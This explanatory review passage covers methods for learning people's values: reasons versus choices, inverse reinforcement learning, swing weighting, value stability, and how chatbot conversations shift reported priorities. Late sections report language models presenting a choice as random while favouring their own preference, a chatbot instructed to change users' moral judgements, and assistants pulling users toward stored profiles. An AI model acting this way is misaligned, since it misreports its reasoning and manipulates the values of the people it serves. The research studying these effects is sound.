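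Research with real users has so far dealt with concrete goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the plan. When the assistant built the walls too high and the user removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But users can see at once that a wall is too high, and they may not notice that an assistant has misjudged how much a value matters to them until it gives bad advice.

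### Combining choices with reasons

A system can also ask people to explain their choices. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to combine these explanations with the choices themselves. It uses the energy survey from Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 876 of the 1,376 participants explained at least one choice, giving 3,229 reasons in total.

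When a person's choices conflict with the reasons they give, Siebert and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Someone who values privacy may still post a photo of their conference talk because they want recognition. But someone who never considers privacy when discussing what to share online probably doesn't value it.

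Take the participant from the earlier example, who gave the options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. The third option leaves energy policy to the market. Suppose her only written reason is that energy companies should take charge, which annotators would label as leadership. Her choices alone rank three values above leadership, although she mentioned none of them. The method assumes that these values had nothing to do with her support for the third option, so it no longer counts that option's 30 points towards them:

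| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after considering her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Leadership is now ahead of cooperation, and cost-effectiveness is level with nature. The score for nature doesn't change because it never included points from the third option. The method has changed this participant's ranking by correcting the impact model for her. A second rule deals with people who give different reasons for different options, and a third breaks ties in favour of values the person has mentioned.

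To evaluate the method, two people who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. In the later version of the study, Liscio and colleagues report that when the two evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. In the original version, which used a slightly different matrix, the figure was 3.31.

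Both figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The choices-only method was seriously handicapped because its matrix ranked cost-effectiveness first for everyone. The evaluators had also read the reasons, so they could be expected to agree more with a method that used them. Even so, they agreed with each other on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both had judged, and nobody asked the participants themselves. Using reasons alone worked almost as well as combining them with choices.

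People may also misunderstand their own reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements come mainly from intuition. If so, people may construct their explanations afterwards. Liscio and colleagues respond that they are interested in values as people deliberate about them. That makes sense for a public consultation, where citizens have to justify their views to others, but less so for quick choices such as what to have for lunch.

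A system could also use conflicts between people's choices and their reasons to decide whom to ask for clarification. Liscio and colleagues simulated this by first checking the reasons of participants with the largest conflicts, but it worked no better than choosing participants at random. Many of the largest conflicts came from people who had given very few reasons, so there was little to check.

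### Should a system believe what people do or what they say?

The argument for inferring values from behaviour is that real choices have consequences. People can say on a questionnaire that nature is important to them without having to pay more for green electricity. Liscio and colleagues prefer to start from behaviour but don't want to rely on it alone. They argue that values are often only implicit in actions, so people also need to reflect on their choices.

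Behaviour can be a poor guide to people's values because they often fail to act on them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people do roughly what is best by their own standards. If a user skips the gym for a year, IRL will infer that health matters little to her, and an agent that relies on this inference will stop suggesting exercise, even if she wants help exercising.

Studies usually find weak to moderate correlations between people's values and their behaviour, so guesses about values based on behaviour would often be wrong. If the correlation is 0.3 and both measures follow a normal distribution, someone who used behaviour to guess which of two people cares more about a value would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.6 would raise this only to about 70%.

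Part of this gap may be noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines experiments in which people either choose between a safer and a riskier lottery or state how much each is worth to them. The two methods can give different estimates of how many people prefer the safer lottery, and errors could explain the difference. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the safer lottery, and that people make mistakes 10% of the time when choosing and 30% of the time when stating a value. Then 74% will choose the safer lottery but only 62% will put a higher value on it, even though no one's preference differs between the two tasks.

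Another part comes from people's beliefs about what their actions achieve, as with the person who loves nature but considers recycling pointless. The remaining cases include people who exaggerate their values and people who want to act on them but don't. Gym attendance can't separate these two groups, but other behaviour can. Someone who pays for a membership, sets an alarm for the early class and asks an app for reminders has made three choices in favour of exercise, even if she switches off the alarm every morning. A person who only wanted to look good in a questionnaire would have little reason to do any of this. An agent can also suggest something easier, such as a ten-minute walk after lunch. If the user accepts, the obstacle was probably time or effort. If the user turns down every suggestion for months, their claim to value health becomes harder to believe.

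Some mistakes are also easier for the user to correct than others. If an agent acts on a user's exaggerated claim about her values, she gets reminders she doesn't want and can tell it to stop. If it treats a bad habit as a value, it will keep suggesting what she already does, and she may never notice the mistake. This is a good reason for a support agent to give more weight to what users say they want, and to ask them about it when their behaviour repeatedly contradicts it.

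## Can value weights and the effects of activities be learned together?

Methods that infer values from behaviour usually assume that the system already knows how each activity affects each value. If it doesn't, it has to learn both the value weights and the effects of activities from the same choices.

### Why choices alone can't separate them

The weighted sum always multiplies a value's weight by an impact on that value. If a system doubles the weight of health and halves every impact on health, the products don't change, so the scores and choices don't change either.

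Requiring the weights to add up to one doesn't help. In this invented example, explanation B multiplies every impact on health by 0.75 and every impact on enjoyment by 1.5, then adjusts the weights to compensate:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (health, enjoyment) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Impacts of cycling | +2, −1 | +1.5, −1.5 |
| Impacts of watching a film | 0, +2 | 0, +3 |
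| Score of cycling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of watching a film | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both explanations predict that the user will watch the film, and they would also make the same prediction about any other activity rescaled in the same way. A system that only has to predict such choices can use either one.

The difference matters when the system takes impacts from another source. Suppose a developer adds a winter walk, using impacts from a published database of +1 for health and −1.5 for enjoyment. The walk scores −0.25 with the weights from explanation A and +0.17 with those from explanation B, so the system suggests it only with the second set of weights.

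To tell the explanations apart, the system needs a fixed scale or separate evidence about impacts. If it knows that cycling has an impact of +2 on health, it can reject explanation B. One known impact per value is enough only if the system already has the correct relative sizes of the other impacts on that value.

### When the user has a different belief about an activity

People choose according to what they think an activity will do. Hannah lives a short ride from work but drives every day. Her support agent has recorded that cycling has an impact of +2 on health and −1 on convenience, and that driving has an impact of 0 on both. If Hannah's weight for health is w and her weight for convenience is 1 − w, cycling scores 2w − (1 − w). The agent infers from her driving that w is below one third, so it also stops suggesting healthy meals.

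In fact, Hannah gives health a weight of 0.8, but she thinks the road is so dangerous that cycling has an impact of −2 on her health. Cycling therefore scores 0.8 × (−2) − 0.2 = −1.8 for her, and would score lower if she cared more about health.

The agent therefore needs two estimates of this impact. It should use Hannah's own estimate to explain her past choices and the most accurate estimate to advise her. If she overestimates the danger, accident figures or a quieter route might change her mind without changing her values. But she may know about a bad junction that is missing from the agent's data, and then the agent should correct its own estimate. If she would be frightened all the way to work, her fear is a real drawback even if the road is safe.

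Her other activities can help the agent decide between the explanations. A low weight for health would also affect what she eats and whether she sees a doctor, whereas a belief about cycling affects only cycling. If she looks after her health in every other way, the agent should first doubt its estimate of how cycling affects health.

This check fails if the person holds the same mistaken belief about every activity that serves the value. Someone who thinks health is mostly luck may expect every healthy habit to do half as much good as it does. They will make the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs who cares half as much about health relative to everything else. To tell which is true, an agent would have to ask the person how much good they expect exercise to do.

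### Important compared with what?

A system could instead ask users how important each value is, but the answers are hard to use without knowing how much the options differ on that value. Decision analysts call this the range problem.

Suppose Omar is choosing between jobs that pay €50,000 to €52,000 a year and leave him 5 to 15 hours a week with his family. He says that financial security is twice as important to him as closeness to his family. The system scores the worst job on each value as 0 and the best as 1, and gives financial security twice the weight. It therefore ranks a job with €52,000 and 5 hours above one with €50,000 and 15 hours. Omar would give up ten hours a week with his family for an extra €2,000 a year, which is far too little for him. When he compared the two values, he was thinking of financial security in general, not of a difference of €2,000.

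On scales like these, a value's weight should increase with the range, which is the difference between the best and worst options. Critics argued early on that people's judgements of importance ignore the range. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) describes two experiments designed to test this. Fischer (1995) later compared three ways of asking for weights and found that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range.

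Swing weighting builds the range into the question. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) uses it partly because it needs few comparisons and non-experts can easily see how it works. For Omar, who also cares about independence, it would go as follows:

1. The system describes an imaginary job that is as bad as the worst real option in every respect. It pays €50,000, leaves five hours a week for his family and has fixed working hours.
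2. It asks which one of these he would most like to raise to the best available level. He chooses family time, which gets 100 points.
3. He rates the other improvements, or swings, against that one.
4. The system divides each number of points by the total, so that the weights add up to one.

| Value | Swing from worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to family | 5 to 15 hours a week | 100 | 0.56 |
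| Independence | Fixed to flexible working hours | 60 | 0.33 |
| Financial security | €50,000 to €52,000 a year | 20 | 0.11 |

Now suppose another employer offers €80,000. The range of salaries is 15 times as wide, so if every extra euro matters equally to Omar, the swing in pay is worth 300 points. The weights become 0.65 for financial security, 0.22 for closeness to family and 0.13 for independence. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* calls such an adjustment a weight correction due to scale. Omar's values haven't changed, and neither has his exchange rate, which is €1,000 a year for one more hour a week with his family. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes a trade-off in these terms, as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. A system that stores the exchange rate can recalculate the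 weights whenever the options change. (In reality, the last €10,000 would probably matter less to Omar than the first, so the system should ask again after such a large change.)

One drawback of the standard method is that nobody is likely to be offered a job that is the worst in every respect. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to respond to an invasive species, raises this objection and uses a more general version of the method, which compares a reference situation with others that each differ from it in one respect. The study also let its expert give ranges instead of exact answers, which produces a range of possible weights. If every combination of weights in that range leads to the same advice, the system doesn't need to narrow the range.

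Swing weighting fixes the scale, but it doesn't separate Omar's values from his beliefs. He might give family time only 30 points because he cares little about closeness, or because he expects his teenage children to spend the extra hours in their rooms. The system can ask him what he thinks the extra time would change.

### Learning the impacts first

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid the rescaling problem by learning the grounding (the impacts) from experts' comparisons and the weights from a person's own behaviour.

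The system learns the grounding in three steps:

1. An expert compares two courses of action, such as two routes, and says how much better one of them serves a value. The answer is a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that they serve it equally well.
2. A neural network estimates the impact of each course of action and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the expert's number. In this method, the number measures the size of the difference instead of the probability of a choice.
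3. The system adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the expert's answers, then repeats the process with more comparisons.

The system then holds these impacts fixed and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also explain why they don't infer the grounding from behaviour. If someone who cares only about sustainability always takes route A, the system learns that A is greener than B and C, but not whether B is greener than C.

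They tested the method on their simulated firefighters and drivers, using 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. The researchers calculated the answers from impacts they had defined, rather than collecting them from people. When they combined the learned impacts using various weights, they ranked pairs of actions correctly more than 98% of the time for the firefighters and every time for the drivers. With the learned impacts, the firefighters' weights were correct to within about 0.002. For the drivers, using learned impacts instead of the correct ones added no further error to the weights.

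The researchers acknowledge that real experts could supply far fewer comparisons. In principle, four well-chosen routes would have been enough for the drivers, because the impacts depended on only three features in a simple way. But a developer usually doesn't know in advance which features matter or how they combine.

Using human experts would also bring back the problem of units. The simulated answers used consistent scales, but one real expert may call a small difference in comfort large, while another may call a big difference in sustainability moderate. The researchers suggest that people who can't give precise comparisons could rate each option on a simple scale, but a 4 for comfort might not be worth as much as a 4 for sustainability. The system could still predict choices by adjusting the weights, but those weights would partly reflect how the experts used their scales.

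### Learning both at once

It would be easier for experts to say only which option is better on each value. However, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* proves that a system can go wrong if it settles on impacts from such rankings before it looks at anyone's choices. Here is the paper's example, with routes as the options:

| Route | Impacts in version 1 (speed, sustainability) | Impacts in version 2 (speed, sustainability) |
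|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Green | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Compromise | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Both versions rank the routes in the same order on each value, speed and sustainability. Suppose a traveller likes the fast route best, then the green one, then the compromise. In version 1, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for sustainability give scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match this preference. No weights work in version 2, because preferring fast to green requires speed to have more than half the weight, while preferring green to the compromise requires it to have less than half. A system that had settled on version 2 could not fit this traveller's choices, but one that learned impacts and weights together could switch to version 1.

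The researchers' method for doing this learns a single grounding for everyone and several sets of weights, each for a group of people:

1. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices.
2. It adjusts both the weights and the impacts to improve those predictions and to keep the groups distinct.
3. It adds a penalty when the impacts contradict the comparisons on single values, and increases the penalty if the contradictions persist.
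4. It repeats these steps, sometimes adding or removing a group or making random changes, and keeps the best solutions.

The researchers tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes. The data included travel time, cost, the number of changes and the interval between trains. The travellers had said nothing about their values, so the researchers assumed three: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. If it was better in only one of these respects, they left the system to determine which route was more comfortable.

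| Method | Choices reproduced | Agreement with the researchers' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts first, then one set of weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| Both together, one set of weights | 80.7% | 100% |
| Both together, three sets of weights | 84.5% | 100% |
| Both together, one set of weights, without the increasing penalty | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
| A model without values | 96.4% | About 50% or lower |

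Learning value weights and the effects of activities together worked better than learning the effects first. But the most accurate models were not required to keep the values' intended meanings. Predicting someone's choices accurately is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned that person's values.

Even when the system agreed fully with the definitions, it could still learn implausible weights. With one set of weights for everyone, it gave comfort a weight of 0.99, which would mean that these travellers hardly cared about time or money. The researchers suspect this happened because they had left comfort undefined in 28% of cases. In those cases, the system could rate whichever route people tended to choose as the more comfortable one, and a high weight on comfort would then account for their choices.

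The version with three groups was more plausible. About 262 travellers mainly valued comfort, 88 time and 38 cost. The system had not used the purpose of the trip to form the groups, yet business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. This suggests that the groups reflect something real, but not necessarily lasting personal values, since the same person may choose a fast train when their employer pays and a cheap one when they buy their own ticket.

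In 2026, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extended the approach to sequences of actions. Its system asks each person which of two sequences they prefer overall and which of the two is better for each value. It keeps asking as it learns, using examples of what it would do based on its current estimates, so that people can correct the mistakes that would affect its behaviour.

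The tests used only simulated people. Fifteen were firefighters, and 28 were users of a self-driving car who cared about achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. For the car users, the system correctly predicted 90.8% of overall preferences but only 74.8% of comfort comparisons. An earlier version that learned from a fixed set of examples predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' overall preferences, but when the researchers trained a simulated firefighter on what that version had learned, the firefighter behaved uselessly.

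These systems also need many answers. Each simulated car user made 100 overall comparisons and 100 for each of the three values before the further questions began. The researchers say that real applications would need fewer questions.

### Does "respectful" mean the same thing to everyone?

All these methods assume that people roughly agree about what promotes a value, so that one grounding can serve everyone. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tested how far people agree about respect. They showed 21 people short animations of a simple farm, in which four computer-controlled characters each owned an orchard. One character moved around picking apples and collecting rubbish, and participants judged whether it was acting respectfully.

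Participants based their judgements on 12 features in total, and only two people used the same set. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Some thought it mattered whether the character collected rubbish before it took an apple, or whether a neighbour had entered its orchard first. An impact model that assigns a fixed number to each action can't represent such judgements, because they depend on what happened earlier.

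When participants judged the same 50 animations, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers trained models to predict these judgements. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained on 30 judgements from one person averaged 59%. A model trained on all 630 judgements from the group scored 48%, so 21 times as much data didn't help when it mixed different ideas of respect.

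Blair and colleagues' own system learns a personal definition in a conversation, which took 16 minutes on average:

1. It shows the user a few very different examples and asks whether and why each one is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the user's judgement depends on and suggests others to consider.
3. The user confirms or corrects the guess, and can explain the examples again.
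4. The system asks about an example it is unsure of, and the language model uses all the answers to judge new examples.

This system scored 68% with explanations of only four examples. A simpler version that used only the explanations from the first step scored 59%. Part of this difference may be because participants changed their minds. Several said that the examples and suggestions had altered their definition of respect, and they judged the 50 animations after the conversation. The simpler version therefore used their old definitions to predict judgements based on their new ones.

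Nobody in this study said how important respect was to them. A system that assumed everyone defined respect the same way would mistake many of these differences in definition for differences in weight. Someone who never clears rubbish from a neighbour's orchard because they consider it intrusive would seem to care less about respect than someone who clears it because they consider it helpful.

Personal definitions are not always worth the effort. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, and agreement was higher, at 0.460. Personal models scored 79% and the shared model 77% when given a list of each scenario's features, but the shared model did better when given images, with 77% against 67%. A developer could therefore start with a shared definition and replace it for users whose judgements it predicts badly.

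### Using activities to shorten the list of values

Even rough knowledge of activities' effects can make it easier to ask about values. Moonen and Tielman used experts' ratings of everyday actions to make shortlists of likely values, and these shortlists made their online survey faster and easier to answer.

People with the shortlist also said they could give the answer they wanted about as often as people with the full list did. The shortlist group averaged 3.01 and the full-list group 2.95, on a scale where 3 meant "most of the questions" and 4 meant all of them.

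The shortlists may still have left out something important. Moonen and Tielman point out that the ratings were high in both groups, which could hide a difference, and that people may not miss a value they haven't seen. Nobody answered with both lists, so the study can't show how many people would have chosen a value that the shortlist left out.

The experts' scores suggest that a shortlist could leave out the user's real reason for an activity. For spending time with friends, only hedonism and stimulation scored high enough for the shortlist. Benevolence, which includes caring for the people one is close to, did not, so someone who visits a friend out of concern would have to choose pleasure or excitement. A system can avoid this by adding a button that shows the full list. It should also treat the answer as a reason for this activity rather than as a value weight, because people can visit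 friends for pleasure without ranking pleasure above their other values.

### When can a system treat the two tasks separately?

A system can learn weights and effects separately if it has good evidence about the effects that doesn't come from the user's choices. It can realistically get such evidence for cost, travel time, fuel use and many health effects. It can then ask the user to compare specific amounts, such as ten hours a week with family and €2,000 a year, so that the weights fit the units of the effects. Before it learns from the user's choices, it also needs to check that the user's beliefs about the activities are similar to its own.

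A system that only predicts choices among familiar options doesn't need to separate weights from impacts. A music app can recommend songs without determining whether a user values calm highly or finds certain songs unusually calming. But to give advice about holidays, it needs to determine which is true.

Learning how much a value matters to the user is hardest to separate from learning how activities affect it when the user is the main source of information on both, as with enjoyment and respect. The system can still ask about each separately, but it can't check the answers against an outside measurement, and what the user means by the value may change during the conversation. The system also has to learn the two together when it knows only which option is better on each value, not by how much, because people's choices then provide evidence about the size of the differences.

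When a choice contradicts the profile, it is usually safer to question the activity's impact first, because a wrong impact affects advice about only that activity, while a wrong weight affects advice about many. Hannah's agent should therefore ask what she thinks of the road before it draws conclusions about her values. It should reconsider the weight it gives to health only if she also makes unexpected choices in other activities that affect her health.

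## Do a person's values stay the same while a system is learning them?

If a user makes unexpected choices in several areas of life, the system may have weighted a value wrongly from the start, or the user's values may have changed since. Suppose Leila's answers in January rank achievement above closeness to her family, and her answers in June reverse the order. She may care more about her family after having a child in the spring. She may have answered at the office in January and at home in June. Or she may have chatted with an assistant about her sister just before answering in June, which left her family on her mind. The system should replace the old weight if Leila has changed, keep separate weights for office and home if the setting explains the difference, and ask again another day if the chat does.

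### How fast do priorities change?

People's priorities change slowly in adulthood. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed up to 11 years of answers from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Universalism changed fastest on average, with its relative importance rising by 0.021 standard deviations a year. At that rate, it would take almost 50 years to rise by one standard deviation. Stimulation and achievement fell by 0.015 a year. Changes were largest in early adulthood.

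By comparison, a single PVQ-RR score with a typical reliability of 0.70 has an error of about 0.55 standard deviations. A system that repeated the questionnaire every year would therefore mostly record noise. Some people change faster than the average, but steady individual trends explained only about 1–2% of the variation in the Dutch scores. The researchers' model didn't explain roughly half of the variation, which is probably measurement error and changes that didn't last.

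Smallenbroek and Stanciu also cite earlier studies in which two measurements of people's values correlated at 0.75 when taken six weeks apart and at 0.56 when taken one to two years apart. Values have little time to change in six weeks, so 0.75 is probably close to the highest correlation these questionnaires can reach. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 gives an underlying stability of about 0.75 over one to two years, although the two figures come from different studies.

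Major events are a better reason than a fixed schedule to ask users about their values again. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three sources of change that Schwartz proposed: events that affect a whole society, such as a war or a pandemic; physical decline with age; and personal events, such as marriage, parenthood or retirement. An assistant often knows about such events because users ask it for help with them.

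### Which values matter at a given moment?

Within a single day, the values people act on can differ greatly from their general ranking. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, call a value's general importance to someone a "value trait" and its importance to them during one activity a "value state". An app prompted participants seven times a day for a week to report what they had been doing and how important nine values had been to them while they did it. The 374 participants reported 13,873 activities.

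The ranking of values during activities differed substantially from the general ranking. The researchers conclude that the importance of a value at a given moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general priorities. Schwartz's circle appeared only in activities that people had chosen, not in those imposed by other people or circumstances. About 30% of the activities were imposed, so a system that learns from behaviour should find out which activities the user chose.

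These results don't mean that a person's value weights change every few hours, because many activities don't affect a given value, and an impact model can represent that without changing the weights. The system needs different weights only if the person would trade off the same two values differently in different situations, for example by giving up more free time for success at work than for success at a hobby.

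### Do people retrieve their values or construct an answer?

One view of elicitation is that people already have priorities, which a good question retrieves with some error. The other is that people form at least part of their answer when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind.

Much of the evidence for construction comes from research on preferences. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) discusses preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking lead to different rankings. For example, people may choose option A over option B but give B a higher rating. Two descriptions of the same option can also lead to different choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human feedback that developers use to train AI models, gives the example of a treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

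Making a decision can also change preferences temporarily. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they decided, then returned to their original level. The shift had disappeared after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make the same moral choice when they face the same question again. In the larger of two studies, 52 people decided which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session. Participants departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12–14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed an answer.

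People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They changed their minds more often when the weights inferred from their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern for someone with stable weights who sometimes chooses the lower-scoring option, so these changes alone are not evidence of construction.

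Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule, two models agreed on only 89% of pairs, because each session had 60 questions. So a little over half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from having so few questions. The rest suggests that people weighed the patients' characteristics differently on different days. Keswani and colleagues point out that this instability concerns choices between actions, not moral values themselves. For example, someone can firmly put equality before efficiency and still hesitate between two patients.

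Some parts of a person's value profile are probably stable, while others probably depend on when the person is asked. Questionnaire scores correlate over years, which would be hard to explain if people made up their answers each time. But when two values are close in importance, which one a person ranks higher may depend on what they happen to be thinking about. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

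Random variation in a person's answers averages out over repeated questions, but the effect of the method does not. A question that tilts answers towards security will do so every time, so a system should check important results with a different kind of question. It can also store a weak preference as a tendency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a lead of 1.1 points for A.

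### How a short conversation shifted reported priorities

A chatbot can influence people's priorities even if nobody intends it to. In the experiment *Deflecting the Value Compass*, chatting about someone else's dilemma briefly shifted people's answers to the PVQ-RR. Rahman and colleagues preregistered the study. Each of the 200 participants gave advice in three rounds and filled in a different third of the questionnaire after each round. All three dilemmas were real and set personal interests against those of other people. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in the city their partner liked.

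The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before they wrote their advice. They sent at least five messages, unless they reached the ten-minute limit first. The models' instructions prohibited recommendations and did not mention any values. The fourth group read a fixed text that restated the considerations in the dilemma and was based on answers from the same three models.

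The main measure was personal focus, which is the average score for openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average for conservation and self-transcendence. The table shows how much more it rose from the first round to the second in each chat group than in the group that read the fixed text:

| Model | Extra rise in personal focus, in scale points | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
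| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the rise divided by the standard deviation of scores in the first round. If scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the sample to between the 64th and 70th percentile. By the third round, in which nobody used a chatbot, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant.

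Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. The centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the raw ratings hardly changed, so participants reported about as much concern for others as before. Their ratings of the chatbot didn't significantly predict how much their priorities shifted.

The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models have a Western leaning towards individual achievement. But the chat groups spent almost four minutes longer on the second round, and the extra thinking may itself have had an effect.

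To keep such a shift out of a user's general profile, Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, remeasuring them later, or using a separate method. The shifted answers are a worse basis for advice about next month, but they may still help predict what the user is about to decide, because the values active during a judgement predict that choice especially well.

The study provides little evidence about lasting change. Participants were advising strangers, and the third round took place in the same session, with no follow-up on another day. The shift might disappear completely, or the effects of many such conversations might add up. One difference appeared only in the third round, when people in the chat groups varied less than those in the control group in how pronounced their priorities were.

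### Does reflection clarify values or change them?

Some changes in a person's values during a conversation could be improvements. After Klingefjord and colleagues' interviews, most participants felt they had a better idea of what mattered to them, and Liscio and colleagues want people to reflect on their choices before a system draws conclusions. If someone has never compared career and family, their considered answer may be a better guide than their first one.

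Reflection is also a way of changing people's values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments that tried to do this and concludes that it is possible. The paper distinguishes between making a value more accessible, so that it comes to mind more easily, and making it more important to the person. A question such as "When did you last help a friend?" makes benevolence more accessible. If the system then asks the user to rate benevolence, it may mistake the effect of the reminder for a lasting priority.

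A new answer can last without being more accurate. Rahman and colleagues report that researchers could still detect the effects of one 30-minute intervention four weeks later. They also describe an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed to change people's moral judgements. Five-minute chats with it changed those judgements for two weeks. Participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, so a user's approval of the conversation is not good evidence that the new answer is more accurate either.

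A developer could test for influence by changing something about the interviewer that is unrelated to the user's values. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on language models. In one test, a user wants a random choice between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they favoured when asked for their own preferences, and they usually presented the choice as random. In a value interview, the developer could randomly assign users to an interviewer whose first example of a value is either comfort or adventure. If the comfort group scores higher on comfort, the interviewer has influenced them.

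Comparing several models isn't enough to tell whether a conversation changed people's values or only clarified them, because the models may share a bias. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved Rahman and colleagues' participants in almost the same direction around Schwartz's circle. A better comparison group would spend the same amount of time reflecting in writing, without AI. If the conversation only clarified people's values, it should move different people in different directions. The profile it produces should also be better than the earlier one at predicting the choices people later make without the assistant.

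Kanwal and Tran argue that systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so developers should limit this influence and make sure that people endorse the changes on reflection. For a value profile, this could mean showing the user their answers from before and after a conversation and asking which they want the assistant to use. The system should wait a day before asking, so that the conversation is no longer fresh.

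### When should a system ask again?

Averaging a user's answers to the same questionnaire from four different days halves the random error, provided the errors are independent. But the average is misleading if the user's priorities changed between those days, so this works best over a few weeks in which nothing major has happened.

A system can use separate weights for work, family and other contexts to represent lasting differences in what a person values in each, but this requires more data. If it divides 40 answers equally among four contexts, the random error in each set of weights is about twice as large as in a single profile based on all 40. The system can reduce this error by starting every context with the general profile and changing a weight only when several choices in that context support the same change.

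A system can also gradually give old evidence less weight. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that does this with the formula

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × latest observation

where λ is the learning rate. Suppose the estimated weight of security is 0.2, but the user's real weight has risen to 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is 0.22 after one observation and about 0.30 after seven. With a rate of 0.5, it reaches 0.30 immediately. But if the 0.4 came from one anxious evening and the real weight is still 0.2, the faster system is now wrong by 0.10 and the slower one by only 0.02. The formula can't tell which has happened.

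Rejected advice is another reason to ask, especially if the user turns down several activities that serve the same value. The system can then use an alignment dialogue to find out what has changed. But a user who politely accepts mediocre advice will never prompt this dialogue, so the system still needs to ask after major events in the user's life.

### Could a system hold users to their old values?

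An outdated profile can affect the user as well as the advice. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the assistant learns from the user, but it also pulls the user's values towards its stored estimate. At each step, the user moves a fraction α of the way towards the estimate. If nothing else influences the user, the two eventually meet at

(λ × user's value + α × assistant's estimate) / (λ + α)

In an illustrative case, the user's weight for security has risen to 0.4 while the estimate is still 0.2. If α is 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight and the estimate meet at 0.33. With a learning rate of 0.02, they meet at 0.26, so the user has given up most of the increase. The profile then matches the user perfectly, and a test of its accuracy would show no error. Nobody has measured how strong the pull is for real users.

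A system can influence a person's values without trying to persuade them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system might serve people's current values so comfortably that they never consider alternatives. If Leila's assistant suggests only quiet holidays because she used to like them, she has fewer chances to discover that she now enjoys adventure. An assistant can reduce this risk by occasionally suggesting something that doesn't fit the user's profile and telling them that it doesn't.

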